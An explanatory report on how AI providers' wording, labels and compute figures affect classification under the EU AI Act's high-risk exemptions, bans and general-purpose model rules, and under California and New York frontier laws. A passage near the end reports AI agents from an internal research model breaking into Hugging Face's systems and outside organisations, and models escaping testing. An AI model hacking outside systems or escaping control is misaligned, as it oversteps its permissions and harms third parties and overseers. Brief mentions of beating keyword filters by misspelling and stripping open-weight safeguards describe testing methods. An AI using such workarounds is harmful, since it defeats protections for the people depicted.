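Summaries are more contentious. The Commission exempts a system that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, because the system only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But if the summary omits the one sentence about a patient's pain at night, the official may refuse a benefit without noticing that anything is missing. The Commission is more careful in its examples on visas and asylum, where a tool that organises a case file qualifies only if it omits no items and does not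 rank the material by importance. It does accept "neutral summaries" of asylum interviews, but a summary cannot be neutral in the way an organised file can, because someone or something has to choose what to include.

The exemption for medical summaries could still be sensible if officials read the full reports. But officials who do so gain less from a summary, so the product is less appealing to buyers if the assumption behind its exemption is true. Sales material promising to save officials from reading long files would be good evidence against the provider's claim to the exemption.

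### The rule on profiling

The profiling rule is the strongest limit on the exemption, because it applies whichever condition the provider relies on. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law. According to the European Commission, profiling has three elements: automated processing, personal data, and the aim of evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. AI systems always involve automated processing, so a provider that wants to deny profiling has to argue that its system does not process personal data or does not aim to evaluate personal aspects of someone.

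Some providers are right to deny that their systems profile people. The Commission accepts that a customs system assessing the risk of goods from their route and description does not profile people. Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling either, if the system draws no conclusions about them. In other examples, the Commission reads the rule broadly and finds profiling in a system that assigns children to state schools by home address, catchment area, siblings at the school and available places. Such a system arguably applies zoning rules to facts about a family without judging the child.

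The profiling rule also leaves less room for strategic drafting because it applies where a system "performs" profiling, whereas the four conditions concern what a system is "intended" to do. If a tool scores applicants' reliability, its provider cannot escape the rule by leaving the score out of the manual. The Commission restores some of that room by telling providers to ask whether the system is "intended to be used" to evaluate people. The definition of profiling gives some support for this, since it refers to the aim of the processing. But an authority can often infer the aim from the output, such as a column headed "reliability" with a number beside each name.

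For hiring tools, the profiling rule may decide more cases than the four conditions do. A provider can plausibly describe extracting dates and job titles from a CV as a preparatory task. But once the software uses them to predict how well the applicant would perform, it profiles that applicant, and the provider loses the exemption.

### Why a human decision does not settle the class

Under the draft guidelines, a provider of hiring software cannot settle the system's class by writing in its assessment that a recruiter always makes the final decision, even though this is often true. Data Protection Report summarises the position as "NO human-in-the-loop exemption".

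The European Commission treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system falls under a listed use, because it does not change what the system is for. Software for ranking applicants has that purpose whether or not a recruiter reads the list. Human involvement can, however, count as evidence that the system meets an exemption condition because its task is procedural or preparatory, or because it only improves finished work. Even so, a provider cannot obtain the exemption "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement.

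This fits the general test, because a system can materially influence a decision through the person who makes it. In one of the Commission's examples, recruiters can review and override a tool's rankings, but the tool is high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. In another, a background check labels some applicants "high risk", and an employer with many applications may reject them without opening their files, even though the process formally includes human review.

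It helps to ask what the person would have seen and done without the system. An official who receives a translated application still has the whole application to judge, but a recruiter who receives only the top five of 300 candidates has not judged the other 295, so the power to override the list is of little use.

The Commission does not apply this reasoning consistently. It classes as high-risk a system that flags possible fraud in applications for sickness benefits, although a human official takes over every flagged case, because the flag can cause delay and further scrutiny. A report that a student's behaviour is consistent with cheating can also cause delay and further scrutiny, yet the system that produces it is exempt. The only clear difference is that a human suspected cheating first in the exam, which hardly makes the system's report less influential.

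Exemptions that rest on human review raise a further difficulty, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but not of exempt ones. The provider of the medical summaries can cite the official's duty to check the reports as a reason for the exemption, which then removes the Act's own rules for making sure that the official checks them. Data protection law and administrative law may still require the checks. Even so, an authority should ask for evidence of the review, such as how often officials open the original reports and how long they spend on them, rather than accept a sentence in the instructions saying that officials must check.

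Splitting the ranking tool into modules does not help a provider claim the exemption either, because the Commission assesses connected tools together. A module that extracts data from CVs can still qualify only if it is "genuinely separable" and its output does not feed a score that influences the decision.

### Convenience functions in regulated products

The Article 6(3) exemption does not apply to AI in regulated products such as machinery, but in 2026 legislators added three paragraphs to Article 6 that narrow when such AI counts as high-risk. In the consolidated text published by Osborne Clarke, paragraph 1a says that a system is not a safety component if it is "solely used" for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

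The exemption in this paragraph depends mainly on the words "solely" and "non-safety". The maker of software that plans routes for warehouse robots could describe it as a way to move more parcels per hour, which is a form of performance optimisation. But if the software also keeps the robots away from workers, efficiency is not its sole use.

Paragraph 1b, the rule on dangerous failures, covers a maker's description that is accurate but incomplete. If a separate sensor stops the robots whenever a person comes near, a fault in the route planner might cause only delays, and the planner could stay outside the high-risk class. Without the sensor, the same fault could send a robot into someone's path. The class depends on the design of the whole machine, which engineers can test by making the software fail under controlled conditions. An inspector can check this more reliably than the exemption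 for listed uses, because no comparable experiment can show whether a summary influenced an official.

The test still leaves room for argument. Almost any component could endanger someone through a long enough chain of events, and paragraph 1b sets no minimum likelihood for the danger. When assessing a failure, a maker may also assume that other safeguards will work, and an authority would have to check that assumption.

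Paragraph 1c concerns the other condition of the product route, that an outside body must assess the product. If a product needs this assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as its use of the radio spectrum, the AI in it does not become high-risk by this route.

Paragraph 1a also applies beyond regulated products, because it applies "for the purposes of this Regulation" and Annex III uses the term "safety component" for AI in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The operator of a water network could therefore argue that software for saving pumping costs is not a safety component, unless its failure would put people at risk. Paragraphs 1a and 1b do not help a company whose AI system is itself the regulated product, as some medical software is, because they only define safety components. Such a company could rely on only one of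 the three new paragraphs, 1c.

### How the register survived

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no exemption, so every system with a listed use was high-risk. Both the Council and the European Parliament wanted to exempt systems that posed little risk. Under the Parliament's position of June 2023, a provider that thought its system posed no significant risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would have had three months to object.

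The negotiations moved towards letting providers decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk. In September 2023, more than a hundred civil society organisations called this a loophole and urged the legislators to return to the original proposal. They warned that companies would have an incentive to declare their systems harmless. The following month, the Parliament's legal service advised that the proposed conditions for exemption gave developers too much discretion, created legal uncertainty and were hard to reconcile with the Act's aim of controlling high-risk systems.

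The final Act of 2024 kept the exemption but added the profiling rule and required providers to produce a written assessment under Article 6(4) and register in the EU database under Article 49(2). The authorities did not get the proposed three months to object, but the database gives them a list of the systems for which providers have claimed the exemption.

In November 2025, before the duty to register exempt systems in the EU database had applied to anyone, the Commission proposed to abolish it. Providers would still have had to document their assessments, but the Commission considered registration a disproportionate burden for systems that were not high-risk. That reasoning assumes that providers classify their systems correctly, which the register was meant to help others check. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in a joint opinion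 in January 2026, arguing that abolishing registration would weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim exemptions they were not entitled to.

The legislators sided with them on the main point, and the regulation adopted in July 2026 keeps the duty with a shorter entry. Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, which prints deleted wording alongside the wording in force, shows nine items for exempted systems. An entry therefore contains at most:

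1. The provider's name and contact details
2. The details of anyone submitting the entry on the provider's behalf
3. The details of the provider's authorised representative
4. The system's trade name and other identifying references
5. Its intended purpose
6. The exemption condition on which the provider relies
7. A short summary of the reasons
8. Whether the system is on the market, in service, withdrawn or recalled
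9. The Member States where it is available

The condition and the summary matter most to anyone who wants to challenge a claim. A journalist or competitor could use them to compare the provider's reasons with its advertising. An entry with only a name and a purpose would show that the provider had claimed an exemption, but not why.

The provider of a high-risk system must publish a description of the data the system uses and how it operates, its declaration of conformity and, in most areas, its instructions for use. The entry for an exempted system doesn't have to include any of these or the full assessment, so the public cannot read the provider's explanation of why the system does no profiling. Entries for police, migration and border control systems go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Those entries also omit the condition and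 the summary, so even the authorities have to ask the provider for its reasons.

### The dispute over the exemption

Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) that the Act contains too many exceptions and relies too heavily on companies assessing themselves.

The case against the exemption is strongest for preparatory work. Whoever prepares a file influences what the decision-maker notices, so a system can shape an outcome without recommending one. The provider benefits from finding little such influence, and it makes this assessment before anyone has seen how officials or recruiters behave with the product. The people affected cannot correct the assessment, because a rejected applicant is unlikely to know that the system exists, let alone that its provider has claimed an exemption. The Commission's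 own examples support this criticism. It classes evidence of cheating as an "improvement" to a supervisor's suspicion even though it has no product to sell, and companies with a commercial interest will easily find similar arguments.

Defenders of self-assessment can reply that the list is too broad to work without an exemption. It covers AI intended for recruitment, which the European Commission takes to include software that schedules interviews or emails applicants to confirm that their application has arrived. Without Article 6(3), the maker of the email tool would need a conformity assessment and a risk management system just to send those confirmations. Many small companies would drop such products or claim that they fell outside the list, and a company that made that claim would leave no assessment or database entry. With an exemption, the provider at least has to give written reasons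 that an authority can later check against the product.

According to Osborne Clarke, Article 6(7) requires the Commission to delete an exemption condition if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that keeping it would leave people less protected. The Commission may also add or modify conditions, but no change may reduce overall protection.

The defenders are right that the Act needs an exemption, since nobody gains from treating a tool that sends confirmation emails like a ranking tool, but their argument about who should apply it is weaker. The Parliament's notification procedure would have spared the email tool the heavy duties and given an authority a chance to object to the exam system before its sale. It would also have required enough staff to read the notifications within three months, and a backlog would have made the procedure a formality. The present system avoids that staffing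 cost but depends on somebody finding the bad claims later. Deleting a faulty condition also requires evidence, much of which would have to come from the register and from inspections. Every item the legislators removed from the register entries therefore makes it harder both to correct bad claims and to delete faulty conditions.

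## Descriptions that keep a system outside the banned practices

A provider that successfully claims the Article 6(3) exemption can still break one of the bans in Article 5. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the exemption only takes a system out of the high-risk class. A system's description matters even more under the bans, because a company can sell a high-risk product after meeting the requirements, but nobody may sell a banned one, and breaking a ban carries the Act's highest fines. Most systems that escape a ban through an exception are high-risk anyway, so a provider that avoids a ban through careful wording can usually sell its system but must still meet the high-risk requirements.

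### What triggers each ban

The bans differ in how much they depend on the provider's account of its product.

| Banned practice | Main trigger | Influence of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation or deception | Objective or effect | Low |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social situation | Objective or effect | Low |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping | How the company collects images | Low |
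| Social scoring | Data and consequences | Medium |
| Inferring race, beliefs or sexual orientation from biometric data | Data and type of inference | Medium |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Purpose and data | High |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Type of inference, data and place, with exceptions for some purposes | High |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Place and purpose of the actual use | Low, because the ban covers only use |
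| Non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | Purpose, or foreseeable output without adequate safeguards | Low |

Careful drafting can do little to avoid the ban on manipulation, because a harmful effect is enough to trigger it. Calling a chatbot a "companion" does not take it outside the ban if it deceives lonely users into ruinous purchases.

Descriptions matter more where a ban concerns a very specific purpose. The European Commission accepts that providers may then have few technical ways to prevent misuse and may have to rely mainly on instructions and terms of use. For example, the provider of a general-purpose system that can infer emotions may not know whether a customer is using it on employees. The Commission expects the provider to forbid that use and to act if it learns that a customer is ignoring the rule.

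A careful description in the technical documentation can protect the seller of an emotion-inference tool, but it doesn't protect the buyer. An employer that infers its employees' emotions breaks the ban even if the provider's terms forbid doing so, because "use" includes any misuse, foreseeable or not. For a high-risk use, by contrast, an authority first has to show a changed purpose under Article 25.

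### Inferring emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, posture or way of typing. It says the ban also protects job applicants and candidates for admission.

A call-centre program that listens to employees and reports who sounds angry clearly violates the ban. Its vendor might try to rename the result, but the simplest renaming fails because the Commission still counts detecting an "angry attitude" in a voice as inferring an emotion.

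A vendor could instead report only what the camera or microphone picks up, such as smiles, and leave the manager to draw the conclusion. The Commission lets a broadcaster count how often its presenters smile, but does not let a supermarket track whether its employees are happy. It says expressions fall under the ban when someone uses them to infer emotions. It is less clear whether this applies when the manager does the inferring, since the ban concerns AI systems that infer emotions.

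"Fatigue" is a more useful label for a vendor because the Act treats fatigue, like pain, as a physical state. The Commission gives the example of a system that warns tired pilots or drivers. A fatigue monitor also falls outside the high-risk entry for emotion recognition, although it can still be high-risk if it evaluates employees' performance. But general stress monitoring and burnout detection remain banned at work, and stress and fatigue can affect the same signals, such as heart rate. An inspector could ask what the developers trained the system to predict. Slow reactions would support the "fatigue" label, but employees' reports of feeling overwhelmed would not.

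"Engagement" is harder to classify. The Commission says a school may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention, but may track where they look during an online exam. A vendor can truthfully say that its engagement score measures gaze if the score is the time a student spends looking at the screen, but not if the software also infers boredom from the student's face. The vendor could still argue that attention is not an emotion, and the Act's recitals do not list it among their examples. The Commission says that "emotions" should be read broadly but that the bans in general should be read narrowly because of the high fines, so a court could rule either way.

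A vendor can also change whom it says the product observes. A call centre is allowed to track its customers' emotions, for instance to help employees cope with angry callers. Both voices are on the call, so "customer sentiment" is an accurate description only if the software ignores the employee. An inspector could test this by playing the software a call between a calm customer and an angry employee. A vendor that switches from analysing voices to analysing only written text has changed the product, not just the description, because text is not biometric data. This is an honest way to narrow the system, even if managers learn much the same about their employees.

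The medical and safety exceptions depend on intention, but the Commission interprets them narrowly. Therapeutic use requires a medical device with the EU's CE mark, and safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. Employers also have to consider less intrusive methods and may not reuse the data for other purposes. A vendor therefore cannot rely on the word "wellbeing" to qualify, and if it calls its product medical, it has to comply with medical device law as well.

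The Commission also permits emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results do not reach HR and cannot affect the employee's assessment or promotion. A vendor can state these conditions in the manual, but only the employer can meet them, so access logs would be better evidence of compliance than the manual.

The Commission's warning about "attitudes" shows that it foresaw renaming, but not that any vendor had done it. A vendor that replaces "emotion" with "engagement" may have removed the emotion score, or may have found that customers disliked the word "emotion".

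Inspectors may have useful evidence from before the ban. As Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out, the Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the ban, so vendors then had less reason to avoid the word "emotion". An inspector could compare an old brochure with the current one and run both versions of the software on the same recordings. If the scores matched, the function would not have changed, though that alone would not prove why the vendor changed the wording.

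### Predicting crime from profiling

The ban on predicting crime covers systems that assess the risk of a person committing an offence "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. In the amended text Osborne Clarke publishes, the ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

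The word "solely" in the ban gives a provider a reason to add another kind of data. Suppose police software scores people by age, family and past behaviour. The provider could add the number of recent burglaries nearby and write that the score draws on several sources. An inspector can test this by changing the burglary figure. If the scores hardly change, they still depend almost entirely on the profile. The ban does not specify how much other data is enough.

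The exception for human assessments is harder to obtain through drafting. The facts must be objective and verifiable, and must exist before the software contributes, so an officer's hunch does not qualify. This is stricter than the Commission's approach to exam cheating, where a suspicion was enough. Dated police files would show what officers knew before they ran the software, but the provider sells the product before any of these files exist and can only use the manual to instruct officers.

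The European Commission also excludes predictions about places, companies and administrative offences from the ban on predicting crime, so a provider could describe its system as making one of these instead. "Area risk" is a fair description of a map of city districts, but a map that marks individual homes is close to a list of people. A benefits agency might say that its model predicts incorrect claims, not criminal fraud. Even if that description avoids the ban, the model could still count as social scoring.

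### Social scoring

One of the European Commission's examples of social scoring is a welfare agency that estimates the probability of fraud from facts such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse or whether the claimant has an internet connection. Detecting fraud is a legitimate aim, and the Commission says the agency could pursue it with relevant, lawfully collected data. The agency's stated purpose therefore does not exempt the system from the ban.

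The ban applies when a system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to worse treatment. That treatment must also be unjustified or disproportionate, or occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. In another of the Commission's examples, a municipality withdraws benefits from residents it scores as "less trustworthy", partly because they returned library books late or volunteered too little.

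Several possible rewordings fail under the Commission's reading. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. "Classification" counts even if it involves no judgement about the person, and an extra inspection is enough to count as worse treatment. Adding a human assessment does not help if the AI score still plays a sufficiently important role in the decision. Having one organisation produce the score and another act on it does not help either.

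A description can still affect which data seem relevant. In the Commission's example of an agency that scores unemployed people for support, age and education are relevant, but marital status and chronic illness are not. An agency that said it was assessing "overall readiness for work" could argue that illness had become relevant. That argument is harder to make where a law specifies which data the agency may use. Otherwise, an authority can ask for the model's list of inputs and question each one. The Commission notes that Poland abandoned, on constitutional grounds, a similar system for profiling unemployed people.

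### The 2026 ban on intimate images

The ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 depends much less on the provider's description. It covers AI that generates or manipulates realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces the ban to the negotiating positions of the Council and the Parliament, not to the Commission's proposal.

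Earlier in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social media platform X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). A ban based only on intended purpose would probably not have covered a general assistant like Grok.

Under the final wording in Osborne Clarke's text, a provider may not sell a system whose intended purpose is to produce such material. Whatever the stated purpose, the provider also breaks the ban if all of the following are true:

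- The system's design, training, capabilities or user-facing functions make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.
- Users can obtain it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably, taking account of foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that comes to light.

An image generator is lawful if it has adequate safeguards or cannot readily produce the banned material. Calling an undressing app a "virtual fitting room" does little to help its provider, because an inspector can upload photographs of volunteers, make ordinary requests and repeat them to see whether the results are reproducible.

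The wording used to describe safeguards can still matter. A provider might present a simple keyword filter as a "layered safety system", but an inspector can test that claim by misspelling the blocked words. Purpose is still decisive for deployers, who break the ban only if they use a system in order to produce such material. This protects an advertising agency that uses an image generator without knowing that its safeguards are weak.

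The condition about technical modification is important for open-weight models because anyone can download and alter them. Their developers can argue that a user who removes the safeguards has significantly modified the system. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on deepfakes of Members of the European Parliament (MEPs), recommends that the ban also cover misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites. Its search for all 720 MEPs on 200 websites found eight with manipulated sexual images online and another 22 on gateway pages, which place links to AI generation tools beside a politician's biography or portrait. These pages only link to the tools, so they have no generated output to test.

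### Whether the same test could work for other bans

Legislators could extend this test most easily to emotion inference. The European Commission already suggests, in a footnote to its guidelines, that the ability to infer emotions may be enough for the prohibition to apply when a company puts a system on the market. This is hard to reconcile with its example of the general-purpose provider that may rely on its terms of use. The Commission also expects providers in general to build in "effective and verifiable" safeguards where feasible and proportionate. But the guidelines are not binding, whereas the 2026 ban makes adequate safeguards part of the law.

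Inferring emotions is often lawful, which makes the banned uses difficult to exclude. A call centre may infer its customers' emotions, and an autistic person may use such a tool privately to understand other people. Intimate images also have lawful uses, since the person shown may consent, but a general image generator can block them without losing much of its usefulness. A general voice assistant would have to detect where it was running and whose voice it was processing to separate lawful emotion inference from banned uses. Its maker could switch off the feature for employers and schools, but call centres would then lose a lawful use. The maker would also have to pay for testing and for people to handle reports of misuse. A small company might drop the feature to avoid these costs.

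A narrower rule could apply the test only to products marketed to employers or schools. Those vendors know where their customers will use the software, so they would find it hard to call the banned use unforeseeable. Makers of general tools would be largely unaffected, although some employers would then use those tools to infer emotions.

The test suits crime prediction and social scoring less well. Ordinary statistical software can produce a risk score, and whether the score is illegal depends on the customer's data and how the customer uses the score. The provider of such software could prevent illegal scoring only by watching its customers closely, and the Commission says that measures to detect misuse should not amount to general monitoring. Authorities would learn more by inspecting the police force or welfare agency that uses the score.

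### Enforcement so far

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement of the 2026 ban. People can complain to them or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission announced no fine or investigation under the AI Act when the ban took effect. Instead, it used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading.

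That announcement does not rule out national decisions on the eight older bans. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes supervision of the bans as highly fragmented, which makes such decisions harder to track. Some countries may not be ready to issue any. The Brussels Times reports that in late November, 81 MEPs raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the new ban. The European Commission has also not finished its guidance on that ban and is accepting comments on the draft until 8 January 2027.

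## Model cards, compute figures and release labels for general-purpose models

The 2026 ban on intimate images depends partly on what a system can do. The EU's rules for general-purpose models go further by classifying models without regard to intended purpose. The more heavily regulated class, for models "with systemic risk", depends on a model's capabilities, for which the law uses training compute as a proxy. A provider cannot leave this class by naming a different use, but it calculates the compute itself, and the label it gives a release can affect which documents it must produce.

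### The compute presumption and how a provider can contest it

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack.

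Under Article 51 in Osborne Clarke's text, a model belongs to the more heavily regulated class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission tells providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run, since they already have to reserve computing capacity in advance. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the total but does not have to notify the Commission. As with the listed uses, regulators receive less information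 from a provider that places itself outside the class, although the AI Office can request the model's technical documentation.

A provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and expects actual or forecast benchmark results. It also strongly advises providers to submit details such as the model's size, training techniques and expected use of tools. It does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk class, because a model with good safeguards still has risks that must be managed. The heavier duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify it again when the facts change substantially or the original information turns out to be misleading.

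These arguments will probably become easier to make. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission confirms that this level will rise over time. A model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ operations falls further behind the best models each year, so its provider may honestly argue that it no longer belongs in the class. A provider could also make a strong model look ordinary by selecting benchmarks it does badly on.

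The threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at all is lower. The Commission's indicative criterion is more than 10²³ operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A model above this level is still outside the rules for general-purpose models if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. A provider gains little by merely calling a broad model a transcription tool, because an inspector can test it on other tasks, such as writing an essay.

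### Which computation counts

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its examples make the rule more precise.

| Activity | Counted towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including data the provider discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into this one | Yes |
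| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No |
| Failed experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |

Some of these distinctions depend on why the provider ran the computation. Running a model on 10 million maths problems is evaluation if the company only reads the scores, but data generation if it keeps the best answers and trains on them. To tell which it was, an inspector would need to see how the company used the answers.

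Distillation leaves a larger gap. A small model can acquire much of a large model's ability by imitating it, but the provider does not have to count the compute used to train the large model. The small model may therefore have high-impact capabilities while its counted compute stays below 10²⁵ floating-point operations. It would then legally belong to the more heavily regulated class, but the Commission currently bases the duty to notify on compute thresholds alone, so the provider would have to classify the model correctly without being prompted by that duty.

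For many language models, the Commission accepts an approximation: operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations

That is 10% below the threshold. The company then trains the model on another 3 trillion tokens of worked solutions to maths and programming problems:

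6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations

The total is now 1.08 × 10²⁵, so the company must notify the Commission. If it treated the later stage as "product tuning" and left it out of the total, it would not notify the Commission.

The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. The true total here is only 20% above the incomplete one, so an inspector who saw only the figure could not tell the omission from an honest error. The margin does not excuse the omission, because a provider that knowingly leaves out a training stage is not giving its best judgement.

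The Commission also expects providers to document their method and assumptions, which are more useful to an inspector than the compute figure. Hardware records provide another check. The later stage would take about a million chip-hours on the chips in one of the Commission's examples, if they ran at half their peak speed. A company would struggle to keep that much use out of its cloud invoices or cluster logs.

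### When a modified model is a new one

A provider cannot reset a model's training compute total by giving an updated version a new name. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, whether the work happens before or after release. The provider has to keep the documentation up to date and add later training to the total.

Providers sometimes prefer an update to count as the same model. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this grace period to their entire lifecycle. A much-improved version built on an old pre-training run therefore appears to keep the later deadline, while a competitor's new model of equal ability does not get it.

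A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. According to its *General FAQ*, this will happen only in exceptional circumstances.

The one-third rule spares small companies from heavy duties for minor changes, but it can leave a model with no responsible provider. If an unrelated company carries out the later training stage in the example, it does not become the provider, because its 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations are only a fifth of the original total. The finished model has had more than 10²⁵ operations, but the original developer did not do the extra training, so under the indicative criterion neither company clearly has to notify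 anyone. The Commission could still find the change significant or designate the model. The original developer cannot create this gap by hiring a contractor, because work done on its behalf counts as its own.

### Labels that affect which documents are due

California and New York regulate "frontier" models, using a training-compute threshold ten times the EU's. According to IRMI, New York defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company could therefore truthfully say that the model in the example is "not a frontier model" under either state's law, even though the EU would require the full set of systemic-risk documents for it.

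| Label | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| "Experimental" or "preview" | Little effect once the public can use the model | Can matter if outsiders receive the model mainly to evaluate it |
| "Internal" | Unsettled | No release report, but a large developer's safety framework must cover internal use |
| "Not a frontier model" | No effect | Decisive if the model is below 10²⁶ operations |
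| "Open source" | Removes some duties, but not for models with systemic risk | No general exemption |

In the EU, the main duties depend on "placing on the market", which includes offering a model free of charge through a chatbot, an app or a programming interface. A public "preview" meets that definition. Signatories of the EU code of practice also promise to give the AI Office a safety report on a systemic-risk model by the time they place it on the market.

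"Internal" is a more useful label because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The European Commission limits this exclusion by treating a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that helps to write a company's commercial software might count as on the market, but the company could dispute whether that use is "essential".

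Whether the EU AI Act covers internal-only models became an urgent question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that OpenAI's own report attributed the broadest confirmed role in the break-in to an "internal-only research model", and argues that companies cannot assume such models are outside the Act. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The case raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

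A provider that labels its model "open source" can be exempt from keeping technical documentation and informing downstream companies, but only if the licence supports the label. The Commission rejects licences that limit use to research or require extra permission above a certain number of users. Anyone can check this by reading the licence.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that the developer must publish the report before or at deployment. Under the statute, giving outsiders a model primarily to develop or evaluate it is not deployment. This exception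 covers a closed trial with a few testing firms, but not an "experimental" model that millions of people use for their own work, even if the developer learns from their complaints.

A developer that keeps a frontier model internal avoids the release report, but parts of the law still apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the developer's safety framework must also assess catastrophic risk from internal use. Large developers must have this framework, while those with revenue below $500 million must still write a less demanding transparency report, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may also come to pose catastrophic risks.

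New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original bill covered models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, but that the final law follows California's definition. This removed one opportunity to manipulate reported costs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also identifies "large" developers by revenue instead of compute. Auditors already check revenue, so developers have less freedom to choose the figure.

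Terms such as "substantially modified" remain open to interpretation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's financial regulator has broad power to write rules under the RAISE Act. The regulator may therefore be able to settle some of these terms. California reviews its frontier definitions every year.

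### Two disputes over missing model cards

Labels have mattered most under voluntary commitments, where the company that made the promise also interprets it. In July 2023, OpenAI, Google and other developers made a commitment to the White House to publish safety reports on significant new models, but only those more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, its name for a long model card that covers safety tests. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get one. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, replied that the model's better performance made a safety report more important. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that the model offered no new ways to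 interact with it and was no more intelligent than o3, for which OpenAI had published a card.

OpenAI's argument is reasonable if a system card exists to describe new dangers, but less so if it exists to inform the businesses that use a particular model. Either way, outsiders cannot tell whether SB 53 would have required a report had it been in force, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's training compute. The EU's rules might not have produced a public card either. They require documentation for authorities and downstream companies, but the only document every provider must publish is a summary of training content.

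Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and opened it to free users within days. It published a model card about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that it had withheld the card because the release was experimental, and that it had already tested the model's safety. Critics found the card too sparse to show whether the testing was adequate. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers had examined the model.

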